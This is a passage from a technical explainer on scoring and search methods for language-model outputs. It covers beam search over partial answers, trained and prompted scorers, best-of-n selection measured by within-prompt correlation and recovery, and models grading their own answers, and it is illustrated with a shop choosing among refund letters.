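The system drops the sentence about the 41 days because it sounds cold. If the system had kept it, the letter would have gone on to explain store credit, ended with an apology, and scored 9. Instead, the shop sends a letter that scored 7. The system would have found the better letter by keeping three openings or by writing all four letters to the end.

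*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) documents a case from a school biology question. The search rejected a path to the correct answer in favour of a path to a wrong one because the wrong one scored slightly higher (−3.041 against −3.050).

### Self-scored search in 2023

The first systems of this kind had the generator score its own steps. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, score a chain of $T$ steps by

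$$\mathcal{E}(s^{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s^t \mid x, s^{1:t-1})^{\lambda}\; C(s^t)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability of writing step $s^t$ after the earlier steps. To get $C$, the system asks the same model a multiple-choice question about whether the step is correct and takes the probability of the "correct" option. With the weight $\lambda = 0.5$ used in the experiments, a step with $P = 0.25$ and $C = 0.81$ contributes 0.45, and a step with $P = 0.64$ and $C = 0.25$ contributes 0.40. A step the model was less likely to write can therefore score higher if the model rates it as more likely to be correct.

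To keep some variety, the system draws chains at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\mathcal{E}/\tau}$, instead of always keeping the top-scoring ones. At $\tau = 0.1$, a chain scoring 0.45 would be chosen over one scoring 0.40 in 62% of draws. Lower values of $\tau$ bring the choice closer to ordinary beam search.

With OpenAI's Codex model, this search raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of Cobbe and colleagues from 72.0% to 80.2% with a single solution per problem. Using only one of the two factors gave 74.5% or 77.1%. The search used about 27,700 tokens per problem, while writing one solution directly used 300.

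Comparing the methods at similar token counts is more informative. With Llama-2 13B, the search solved 46.1% of the same problems using 12,600 tokens per problem, while majority voting solved 41.8% using 13,900. On two sets of commonsense questions, the search did slightly worse than voting. Xie and colleagues attribute this to shorter chains of reasoning, which leave fewer errors to catch. The scores also separated right from wrong answers much less well on commonsense questions than on arithmetic. The model sometimes gave a correct program a low score because a variable was badly named.

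*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger improvement on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 proposed one equation at a time and rated whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rated each option three times, and the system kept the five best options at each step. This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, whereas GPT-4 solved 4% when it reasoned straight through. Choosing perfectly among 100 such straight-through attempts per game would have solved 49%.

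This game is unusually well suited to partial scoring. About 60% of the straight-through attempts had failed after the first equation, and failure is fairly easy to spot when only two or three numbers remain. For creative writing, where coherence is harder to rate, Yao and colleagues had the model compare partial solutions and vote for the most promising. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach to Searching for the Most Promising Intermediate Thought* (2024) also compares intermediate steps, two at a time.

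Beam search never returns to a beginning that it has dropped. Yao and colleagues also describe a search that follows one path until its score falls too low, then backs up and tries another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, built a system that rewinds in this way to avoid harmful replies. It tries a short continuation, asks the model whether the reply so far is harmful, records +1 for "harmless" or −1 for "harmful", and goes back to try again. It asks each question twice with the options swapped, in case the model favours option A. The next continuation to try is the one with the highest

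$$v + c \cdot p\,\frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{total}}}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is the average score of the texts explored so far that begin with this continuation, $p$ is the model's probability of writing it, $n$ is how often the system has tried it, $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries across all the alternatives, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose two continuations have equal average scores. One has a probability of 0.6 and eight tries, and the other has 0.3 and one try. Their exploration terms are 0.20 and 0.45, so the less familiar continuation is next. After enough tries, the system commits to a continuation, favouring the ones it visited most.

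This raised the share of harmless replies from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97%, as graded by GPT-4, without making the replies less helpful. LLaMA 30B had no safety training, so a current assistant would have much less room to improve.

### Predicting instead of assessing

A scorer can check a complete letter against a rubric. For an unfinished letter, it has to predict how good the letter will be once the generator has finished it. Researchers call the beginning of an answer a *prefix*, and the ideal score for a prefix $p$ is its expected final quality:

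$$V(x,p) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\,r(x,\; p \oplus c)\,\right]$$

where $c$ is the rest of the answer as this generator might write it, $p \oplus c$ is the complete answer, and $r$ is its quality. This value depends on the generator as well as the text, since a strong model may recover from an opening that a weak model can't.

A reward model trained only on complete answers can give partial ones arbitrary scores, according to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* warns that stopping in the middle of a word can lower the score of a better partial answer. Stopping only at the end of a sentence or line avoids this.

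Early text also contains little evidence about the finished answer. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used 50 prompts to compare a reward model's scores for partial answers with its scores for the finished answers. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. If some prompts get higher scores than others, these figures overstate how well early scores would rank several openings for the same prompt. They also don't show whether either score is accurate, since both come from the same reward model.

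Some criteria suit partial answers much better than others:

| Criterion for the refund letter | What the opening sentence can settle |
|---|---|
| Is in the customer's language | Nearly everything |
| Contains no false statement about the policy | Only failure, since a later sentence may still be false |
| Names something the customer can still do | Only success, since a later sentence may still add it |
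| Stays under 150 words | Almost nothing |

The best criteria for pruning partial answers cover failures that are hard to undo, such as harmful content or a false claim on which the rest of the answer depends. Completeness should be scored later, because a yes/no scorer that checks whether an opening offers store credit will penalise answers that would have offered it in the next sentence. Adding a third verdict, "still open", would help, as "maybe" did in the Game of 24.

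### Judging a prefix by the gain it brings

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measure how much a prefix helps. They give a mathematics problem to a small model $s$ with and without the prefix, and define the prefix's *gain* as

$$g_s(x,p) = q_s(x,p) - q_s(x,\varnothing)$$

where $q_s(x,p)$ is the share of attempts that succeed when the model continues from the prefix, and $q_s(x,\varnothing)$ is the share that succeed from scratch. A model that solves two of eight attempts alone and five of eight with the prefix gives a gain of 0.375. The measure can differ from a judgement of correctness, because a correct step may lead nowhere and an incomplete one may contain the key idea.

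The researchers cut solutions at six points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and averaged the rescaled gains of six small models at each point. The average gain rose over the course of solutions that ended correctly, but in those that ended wrongly it stayed near zero at first and fell sharply only later. A system that prunes after the first step therefore has little evidence of which solutions will fail, even with an excellent scorer.

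Subtracting $q_s(x,\varnothing)$ is meant to separate the usefulness of a prefix from the difficulty of the problem. It doesn't help to choose between prefixes for the same problem, because for any one model it subtracts the same number from each prefix's score and leaves their order unchanged.

Measuring gains during a search would take a lot of computation, so Zhou and colleagues trained a scorer to predict which of two prefixes has the higher gain. They compared it with three other trained scorers built on the same base model. This table shows the percentage of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 that Llama-3.1-8B solved with beam search.

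| What the scorer learned to predict | N = 4 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each step is correct | 43.2 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| The value of the prefix | 42.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| How the steps connect to the final outcome | 50.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| The gain from the prefix | 57.4 | 68.0 | 73.6 |

The scorer for step correctness tended to pick long solutions that were right line by line but kept repeating themselves after reaching the answer. Some of the differences between the scorers may come from the training data, because only the value and gain scorers learned from the same solutions. The subtraction can't explain much of the difference between those two, since Zhou and colleagues trained on pairs of prefixes for the same problem. The use of six different models to measure success is a more likely cause.

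Gains require answers that software can check. The shop could estimate something similar by completing each opening three times and scoring the letters against its rubric. But four openings would then produce 12 complete letters, and the shop might as well send the best one.

### The move to trained scorers

Much of the work on partial answers in 2025 and 2026 trains the scorer instead of relying on a prompt. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025), for example, trains a language model to estimate the value of partial solutions, using the reasons it writes for its own estimates. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) says that tree search finds better answers from fewer samples than best-of-n on harder problems, but that the sparse signal guiding the search is a weakness.

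Dalal and colleagues showed how much the choice of scorer matters by comparing two scorers and keeping everything else the same. Three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with beam widths from 1 to 4. One scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, measured by the probability it assigned to the words. The other was a small model trained to judge whether steps in mathematical solutions are correct.

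| Generator | Change at width 4, own confidence | Change at width 4, trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

These results come from scoring partial answers by confidence in their wording, so they don't rule out scorers prompted to judge a named criterion. In the biology questions, the two top-scoring partial answers differed by less than 0.1 points in 44% of selections, so the choice was close to random. Anyone running a beam search can check for such narrow margins in a small trial, without knowing the right answers.

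With a trained scorer, beam search can beat best-of-n for the same amount of sampling. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) found this for questions about images when the system kept only the best partial answer at each step. Besides a better scorer, the search may also need a better rule for choosing which branch to explore. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), accuracy fell beyond a moderate search budget until the researchers changed that rule.

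Gambit, a system by Yang and colleagues, runs a fixed number of solutions side by side. A small trained network scores each step using the generator's internal activity at the end of that step. At regular intervals, the system stops the solutions with the lowest average scores and starts new branches from the best ones. Because early evidence is weak, no solution can branch until it has reached a minimum length. A vote weighted by score picks the final answer.

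On one hard AIME problem, branching 64 times from the top-scored prefix produced correct solutions 87.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for independent attempts. The researchers chose that problem as an illustration, and the average benefit was much smaller. Gambit's largest gains over methods that only prune were 6.7 points on one competition and 3.3 points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Gambit also used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent sampling.

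### The same prompted scorers on complete and partial answers

The September 2026 study that compared scoring formats also tested prompted scorers in both best-of-n and beam search. Zhang, Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 science and 200 medical questions. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were the scorers, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers each method returned.

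Best-of-n beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, scorer, subject and number of candidates. The average gain was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40, on a scale where 100 is a perfect answer. The candidates were on average about as good as a single answer, so the gain came from selection.

In beam search, each step ended at the next line break. The scorer's instruction was to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, that the partial answer would lead to a complete, high-quality one if the same generator continued it. Under this instruction, a sound but incomplete answer could score high, and an answer with an error that would be hard to recover from should score low.

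| Generator and subject | Single answer | Scorer | N = 4, B = 1 | N = 8, B = 2 | N = 20, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
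| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Beam search improved with larger budgets every time, but with Llama on science questions it never matched a single answer. Averaged over the eight rows, beam search with four continuations per step scored 0.9 points below a single answer, while best-of-n with four candidates scored 7.8 points above it. With 20 continuations per step, beam search scored 10.5 points above a single answer.

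Llama lost 14.6 points in science with GPT-OSS-20B, even though picking one of four continuations at random would give roughly the same result as writing a single answer. Either the scores favoured the worse continuations, or something else in the procedure lowered the result. One possible cause is the limit of 30 steps, because an answer with more than 30 lines would reach the final selection unfinished, and Llama may have written many answers of that length.

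Revising a complete answer was more reliable than searching over partial ones. The scorer picked one to three general weaknesses from a fixed list, such as missing parts or unsupported claims, and wrote specific feedback for the generator. One revision raised the average grade in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

The scorers and the final grader used the same rubric for each question, but the generator never saw it. Best-of-n and beam search therefore selected answers by the same criteria used to grade them. The gains show that a smaller model can apply a given rubric well enough to find answers that a larger model will also rate highly on it. They don't show that people would prefer those answers, or that the answers are better in ways the rubric leaves out. The rubrics came with the questions, and a scorer that had to write its own would probably gain less. Beam search still failed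 on Llama's science answers, even though the scorer had the grader's rubric.

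## How often the top-scored answer is the best one

To check its scorer, the shop might have staff grade a few hundred old letters, then measure how closely the scores follow the grades. The usual measure is correlation, which is 1 when scores and grades rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend. A scorer can have a high correlation across all the letters and still be unable to tell which of two letters to the same customer is better.

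### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Suppose one customer asks where a parcel is, which is easy to answer, and another asks for a refund on day 41, which is hard. The generator writes three letters to each.

| Request | Staff grades | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Refund on day 41 | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |

The correlation across the six letters is 0.93 only because the first request is easier than the second. All three letters to each customer get the same score, so the scores don't help the shop choose which one to send.

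*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) deliberately includes an automatic measure that scores translations using only the source text. Because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, it can reflect how hard the sentence is to translate but not which translation is better. A sound method for comparing measures should therefore rank it low, which makes it a useful check on the method.

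One can separate the two kinds of agreement by subtracting each prompt's average. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes the score $S_{x,i}$ of candidate $i$ for prompt $x$, and its reference grade $O_{x,i}$, as

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x^S + \varepsilon_{x,i}^S, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu_x^O + \varepsilon_{x,i}^O$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average over all candidates for the prompt, and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is how far one candidate lies above or below it. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between $\varepsilon^S$ and $\varepsilon^O$. Only these deviations affect which candidate wins.

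### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

Two further measures describe the choice itself. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the scorer picks the candidate with the highest reference grade. *Recovery* is the share of the possible gain that selection achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the scorer's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best candidates} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

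Each term is an average over prompts. Recovery is 0% for a scorer that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best candidate.

Landesberg gives an example with four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the scorer gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, so recovery is zero. Ruling out bad candidates doesn't help much here. A scorer that drops the worst candidate but ties the other three raises the average to 0.76, a recovery of 13%. One that drops the worst two but ties the best two still recovers only 37%.

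Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how much worse the chosen answer is than the best one. If the candidates were worth 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.50, picking the second would count as a failure, although it achieves almost all of the possible gain. Recovery is therefore usually a better guide to whether selection is worthwhile.

The overall correlation can't replace either measure. Landesberg sketches a proof that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the variation lies between prompts.

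### When recovery equals the correlation

In one simple case, the within-prompt correlation gives the recovery exactly. It is the jointly normal case behind the earlier formula for the gain from selection. Let $s$ be a candidate's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate's quality is then

$$q = \mu + \sigma\left(\rho\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z\right)$$

where $\rho$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have the same meanings as in that formula, and $z$ is a standard normal variable that is independent of the score. It stands for everything about quality that the score misses.

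The system picks the candidate with the highest $s$. The expected value of that score is $m_n$, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Picking by $s$ has no effect on $z$, which still averages zero. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

A perfect scorer has $\rho = 1$ and gains $\sigma m_n$. Dividing a scorer's gain, $\rho \sigma m_n$, by the perfect scorer's gain leaves $\rho$, so recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, regardless of the number of candidates or their spread.

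Suppose the letters' quality has a standard deviation of one point. If the scores have a correlation of 0.27 with quality, choosing the top-scored letter gains 0.28 points with four candidates and 0.48 with sixteen. With a correlation of 0.5, it gains 0.51 points with only four candidates, so improving the scorer can help more than quadrupling the number of candidates.

### The best-of-4 study of March 2026

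Landesberg measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models and compare them. Each prompt had five answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two under the same instructions and a third under different ones, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. The fifth was deliberately bad, and Landesberg left it out of the main analysis.

The study used GPT-5 as the scorer, with instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and to return a single number from 0 to 100 without an explanation. The test therefore covers one overall score, not separate scores for each criterion.

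The reference grades came with the data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data set, and its reference grades also come from GPT-5, not from people. In the results below, "best" therefore means the answer with the highest reference grade.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
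| Pairs of candidates with equal scores | 66.5% |
| Correct order when scores and grades both differ | 67.6% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

A random pick from four candidates would be the best about 25% of the time, so the scorer improved on chance by less than seven percentage points. Other figures in the study imply that the average grade was about 0.76 for a random pick, 0.78 for the scorer's pick and 0.85 for the best candidate.

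Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in scores and 81% of the variation in reference grades. Given these shares, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the scores had been unrelated to quality within every prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41, and few people checking the scorer would have noticed a problem.

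Scores that work poorly for choosing an answer can still work well for comparing systems. Landesberg and Narayan used scores from the small model GPT-4.1-nano to rank five systems, including the deliberately bad one, by average quality over hundreds or thousands of prompts. The raw scores ranked 91% of pairs of systems correctly. Errors on individual answers largely cancel in an average over many prompts, but each choice of an answer depends on only a handful of scores.

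Including bad answers in a benchmark can easily make a scorer look better than it is. When they were added to Landesberg's test, the overall correlation across all five answers rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the scorer was no better at separating the four serious answers. A shop that tests its scorer on good letters mixed with gibberish would learn little about how the scorer chooses between two decent letters.

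### Where the ties come from

Ties are a large part of the problem. On a subset of 500 prompts, at least two candidates tied for the top score 99% of the time. The scorer mostly eliminated weaker candidates, and a random draw then picked the answer from those left.

The scale had 101 possible values, but the scorer used only about 20. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that a scale with 20 levels lowered recovery only slightly, from 57.6% to 54.9%. Ten levels gave 51.1% and five gave 40.8%. So a 1-to-5 scale can lower recovery substantially, but having 20 levels doesn't explain a recovery of 21%.

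Landesberg also rounded the real scores to 20 levels, and recovery stayed at 20.7% on the prompts in that test. Landesberg concludes that coarse scoring isn't the whole cause. The test is weak evidence for this because the scores already had only about 20 values, so rounding could change very little. Rounding also didn't change recovery on three other data sets, where the share of ties stayed exactly the same.

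How a scorer uses the scale probably matters more than how many levels it has. In *From Scores to Signs* (2026), Sood reanalysed a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data, scored by GPT-4.1-nano. On a scale from 0 to 1, 61% of the scores were exactly 0.85. A finer scale wouldn't help much if most answers still got the same number.

Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The scores tied in 47% of the pairs, and the better answer scored higher in 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). Those 22 include all 18 pairs that had a deliberately bad answer, but only four of the eight pairs that didn't, which is what guessing would give.

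When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of the 500 prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new differences between scores were probably noise. Scoring each answer once, then rescoring only the top two when their scores were close, gave most of the benefit with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

*Calibration* adjusts scores to match reference grades on average. It can't solve the problem if it only stretches or compresses the scale, because that never moves a lower-scored candidate above a higher-scored one. When Landesberg calibrated five scorers, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

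### Asking which answer is better

A scorer that gives two answers the same mark may still be able to identify the better one. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly, allowing a tie only if they were indistinguishable.

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference grades differed. The direct comparison nearly always favored one answer, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Across all the pairs, its accuracy rose with the gap in quality, from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery of both methods.

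Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and the evidence for four is mixed. Landesberg first reused existing comparisons on 3,741 prompts, giving each candidate credit for its wins. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompt had all six comparisons that four candidates require. A stricter test then compared every pair:

| Scorer | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
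|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing pairs did worse here with both scorers and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, so the differences may be partly due to chance. Position bias is another possible cause, because there were six calls for six pairs, so each pair appeared in only one order. Guan and Du's more successful tournament used both orders and several named aspects.

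### Other scorers and other candidates

Landesberg ran five more scorers on a shared sample of 500 prompts, with separate scores for each answer.

| Scorer | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
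| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every scorer. Recovery was always within about six points of the within-prompt correlation, close to what the simple normal case predicts, even though the scores had many ties. As a scorer, GPT-5.2 recovered more than three times as much as Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote three of the four candidates.

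The paper also gives a rule of thumb that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The table behind this rule calls for caution because it gives 0.17 as the correlation needed for 25% recovery, but the main scorer had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

Solutions to mathematics problems can be labelled objectively. On 512 problems with 32 candidate solutions each, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The two correlations are closer here because only 30% of the variation in correctness was between problems, so knowing which problems are hard raised the overall correlation less.

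Most users draw all their candidates from one model under one set of instructions. In a small pilot of this setup, Landesberg had Llama 3.3 70B write four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini score them, and GPT-5.2 supply the reference grades. The scores and grades had a correlation of 0.70 overall but 0.29 within prompts. Recovery was only 2.2%, and top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, barely above chance.

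This pilot is the closest match to ordinary best-of-n, but its 24 prompts are far too few to estimate how well selection works among candidates from a single model. In the main study, an estimate of recovery from about 500 prompts had a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so for 24 prompts it would be more than 25 points. The pilot does give a reason to test single-model candidates further.

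### What the reference grades leave uncertain

If the stored grades are the ones Landesberg and Narayan describe, the main study measures agreement with GPT-5, whose grades may differ from people's preferences. GPT-5.2's high recovery could come partly from the fact that it favors the same kinds of answers as GPT-5.

The grades are also noisy, because GPT-5 graded each answer only once, with some randomness in its sampling. This noise lowers the correlation. It also exaggerates how much a perfect scorer could gain, since the highest of four noisy grades is partly due to luck. Both effects make recovery look worse than it is.

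The main scorer's identity is also uncertain. Landesberg names the August 2025 version of GPT-5, run at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan, who used the same version for their reference grades, report that it didn't offer temperature 0. Their scorer was GPT-4.1-nano. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano separately against grades from GPT-5.2, its correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as the headline results. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% in the 40-prompt test, nearly four times the headline figure.

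One explanation is that the headline scores came from GPT-4.1-nano. If so, the 21% describes a small, cheap scorer and is a poor guide to what a strong one can do, and part of the jump to 61% with direct comparison came from switching to a stronger model. The gap between the two kinds of correlation appeared with every scorer in the study, so it doesn't depend on which model produced the headline scores.

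### Choosing among research reports

Longer outputs give a scorer more places to miss a mistake. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on the work of research agents, which are models that search for sources, read them and write a report. They took a run by a strong agent and had a language model add one flaw, such as an invented finding or a citation to the wrong source. Two annotators checked that the flaw was present in the edited version and absent from the original. The scorer succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

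The benchmark has 472 such pairs. The best of 14 scorers succeeded on 45.7% of flaws in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% of flaws in its use of tools and 47.5% of flaws in the final report. The baseline for guessing isn't 50% here, because a tie counts as a failure, and scorers that rate a few criteria from 1 to 5 will often give two nearly identical reports the same total.

To imitate best-of-n, the researchers grouped each original with four to seven flawed versions of it. The scorer had to rate the original above all of them, so a single tie counted as a failure. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs. It fell most when scorers judged the whole research process, and less when they judged final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare. A scorer's accuracy on pairs can therefore overstate how often it will pick the best of several candidates.

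When GPT-5.4 judged a short passage instead of the whole text, its success rate with a rubric rose from 38.0% to 55.3% for reports and from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning. In that test, however, the scorer was given the passage or step that contained the flaw. In real use, nobody would know in advance where the flaws are, so a system would have to score every passage and combine the results.

In a smaller comparison, rubrics helped all four scorers find flaws in final reports. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged single passages, its success rate was 56.9% with a rubric and 23.2% without. When scorers judged the research process, rubrics had mixed and sometimes negative effects, especially for weaker scorers.

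These results measure sensitivity to small flaws, not how much quality a user loses. One planted flaw changed "admits" to "admit", which would hardly matter to a reader. A different one replaced one selenium compound with another, which made a scientific claim false. Real candidates usually differ in many ways, which can make the better one easier to find, or harder if a weak report is also more polished.

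### What to measure before relying on a scorer

A user can run a trial that matches the intended use. For the shop, it would have four steps:

1. Take a random sample of real customer requests, and generate as many letters for each as the finished system will.
2. Have staff grade every letter without seeing the scores.
3. Score the letters with the final rubric and the final rule for combining grades.
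4. Calculate recovery, top-1 accuracy, the within-prompt correlation, and how often letters tie for first place.

Suppose staff give a random letter 6.8 on average, the scorer's picks 7.2 and the best letters 8.4. The scorer's picks improve on a random letter by 0.4 points out of a possible 1.6, so recovery is 25%. The shop should look at the 0.4 points as well as the percentage, because when the letters are nearly identical, even a high recovery adds little to the score.

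If recovery is low, the other figures may help explain why. If many letters tie for first place, the shop could try a scale that the scorer uses more fully, or direct comparisons between letters. If ties are rare and the within-prompt correlation is still low, the scorer is ranking letters badly, and the shop needs better criteria or a stronger model. Calculating the within-prompt correlation separately for each criterion can help show whether the problem lies with only one of them.

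With 100 requests, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way if the data resemble Landesberg's. That is precise enough to distinguish a scorer with 20% recovery from one with 70%, but not two versions of a rubric whose recovery differs by five points. The margin depends mainly on the number of requests, because letters to the same customer share much of what makes them good or bad.

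Staff grades are also noisy. If two people grade every letter, the shop can use one person's grades to pick the best letter and the other's to measure how good it is. This keeps grades that are too high by chance from exaggerating what perfect selection could achieve. The shop can also measure how well one person's grades pick out the letters that the other rates highly, which is a more realistic target for the scorer than 100%.

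The shop may also want to know when to ask a person to choose. In Landesberg's study, asking the scorer for a range around each score helped identify the prompts where a correction was worth more, because those prompts tended to have wider ranges. The size of the top-scored answer's lead was a worse guide, as it was almost unrelated to how much a better choice would have gained. When a perfect grader could choose the answers for a quarter of the prompts, selecting those prompts by the width of the range achieved 26% of the possible improvement over selecting them at random, compared with 5% for the size of the lead.

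## How well a model can grade its own answers

The simplest version of the method uses the same model to write and score the answers. The shop's model writes three refund letters, then grades them in response to a second prompt. The model sometimes writes a letter that it would grade poorly, partly because the software draws tokens at random. Self-grading can catch slips like this, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from something the model doesn't know.

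### Why checking can be easier than producing

Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this a computational gap between producing and checking. They distinguish it from a factual gap, like the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list, and an aesthetic gap, like being able to admire prose one couldn't write.

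To study the factual gap, researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.

The pattern is similar for real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the right final score for about half of a sample of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When the question already contained a score, the model accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it checked one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, and the two verdicts were independent, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the incorrect one 2% of the time. With a random pick in the remaining cases, it would choose correctly 84% of the time. Judging its own answers would probably be harder, because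 the researchers supplied the incorrect scores in this test, and the calculation assumes that one of the two scores is always correct.

Comparing candidates can also show the scorer which details to check. If one letter gives the return period as 30 days and another as 60, at least one is wrong. A scorer that sees only one letter has no particular reason to check the number.

### Why a gap in knowledge can hide itself

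Suppose the shop leaves its policy out of both prompts, and the model has picked up a false return period of 60 days from its training data. It writes this in a letter, grades the letter using the same false information, and gives it 10 for accuracy. Comparing the three letters doesn't help if they all contain the mistake. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues more generally that a model may be most overconfident when checking the answers it produces most easily.

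*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a larger model judge pairs of answers from a smaller one. The larger model was less accurate on requests where it had failed to repair a flawed answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models it tested on medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

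Outdated facts are a related problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models began producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. If the shop had recently cut its return period from 60 days to 30, a scorer working from memory might approve both numbers. Putting the policy in the scorer's prompt avoids this, since the scorer then only has to compare the answer with the policy.

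### Which tasks benefit

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the value of checking for 37 open models on nine tasks. Their measure estimates how much accuracy improves if a generator keeps writing answers until the scorer accepts one:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a$$

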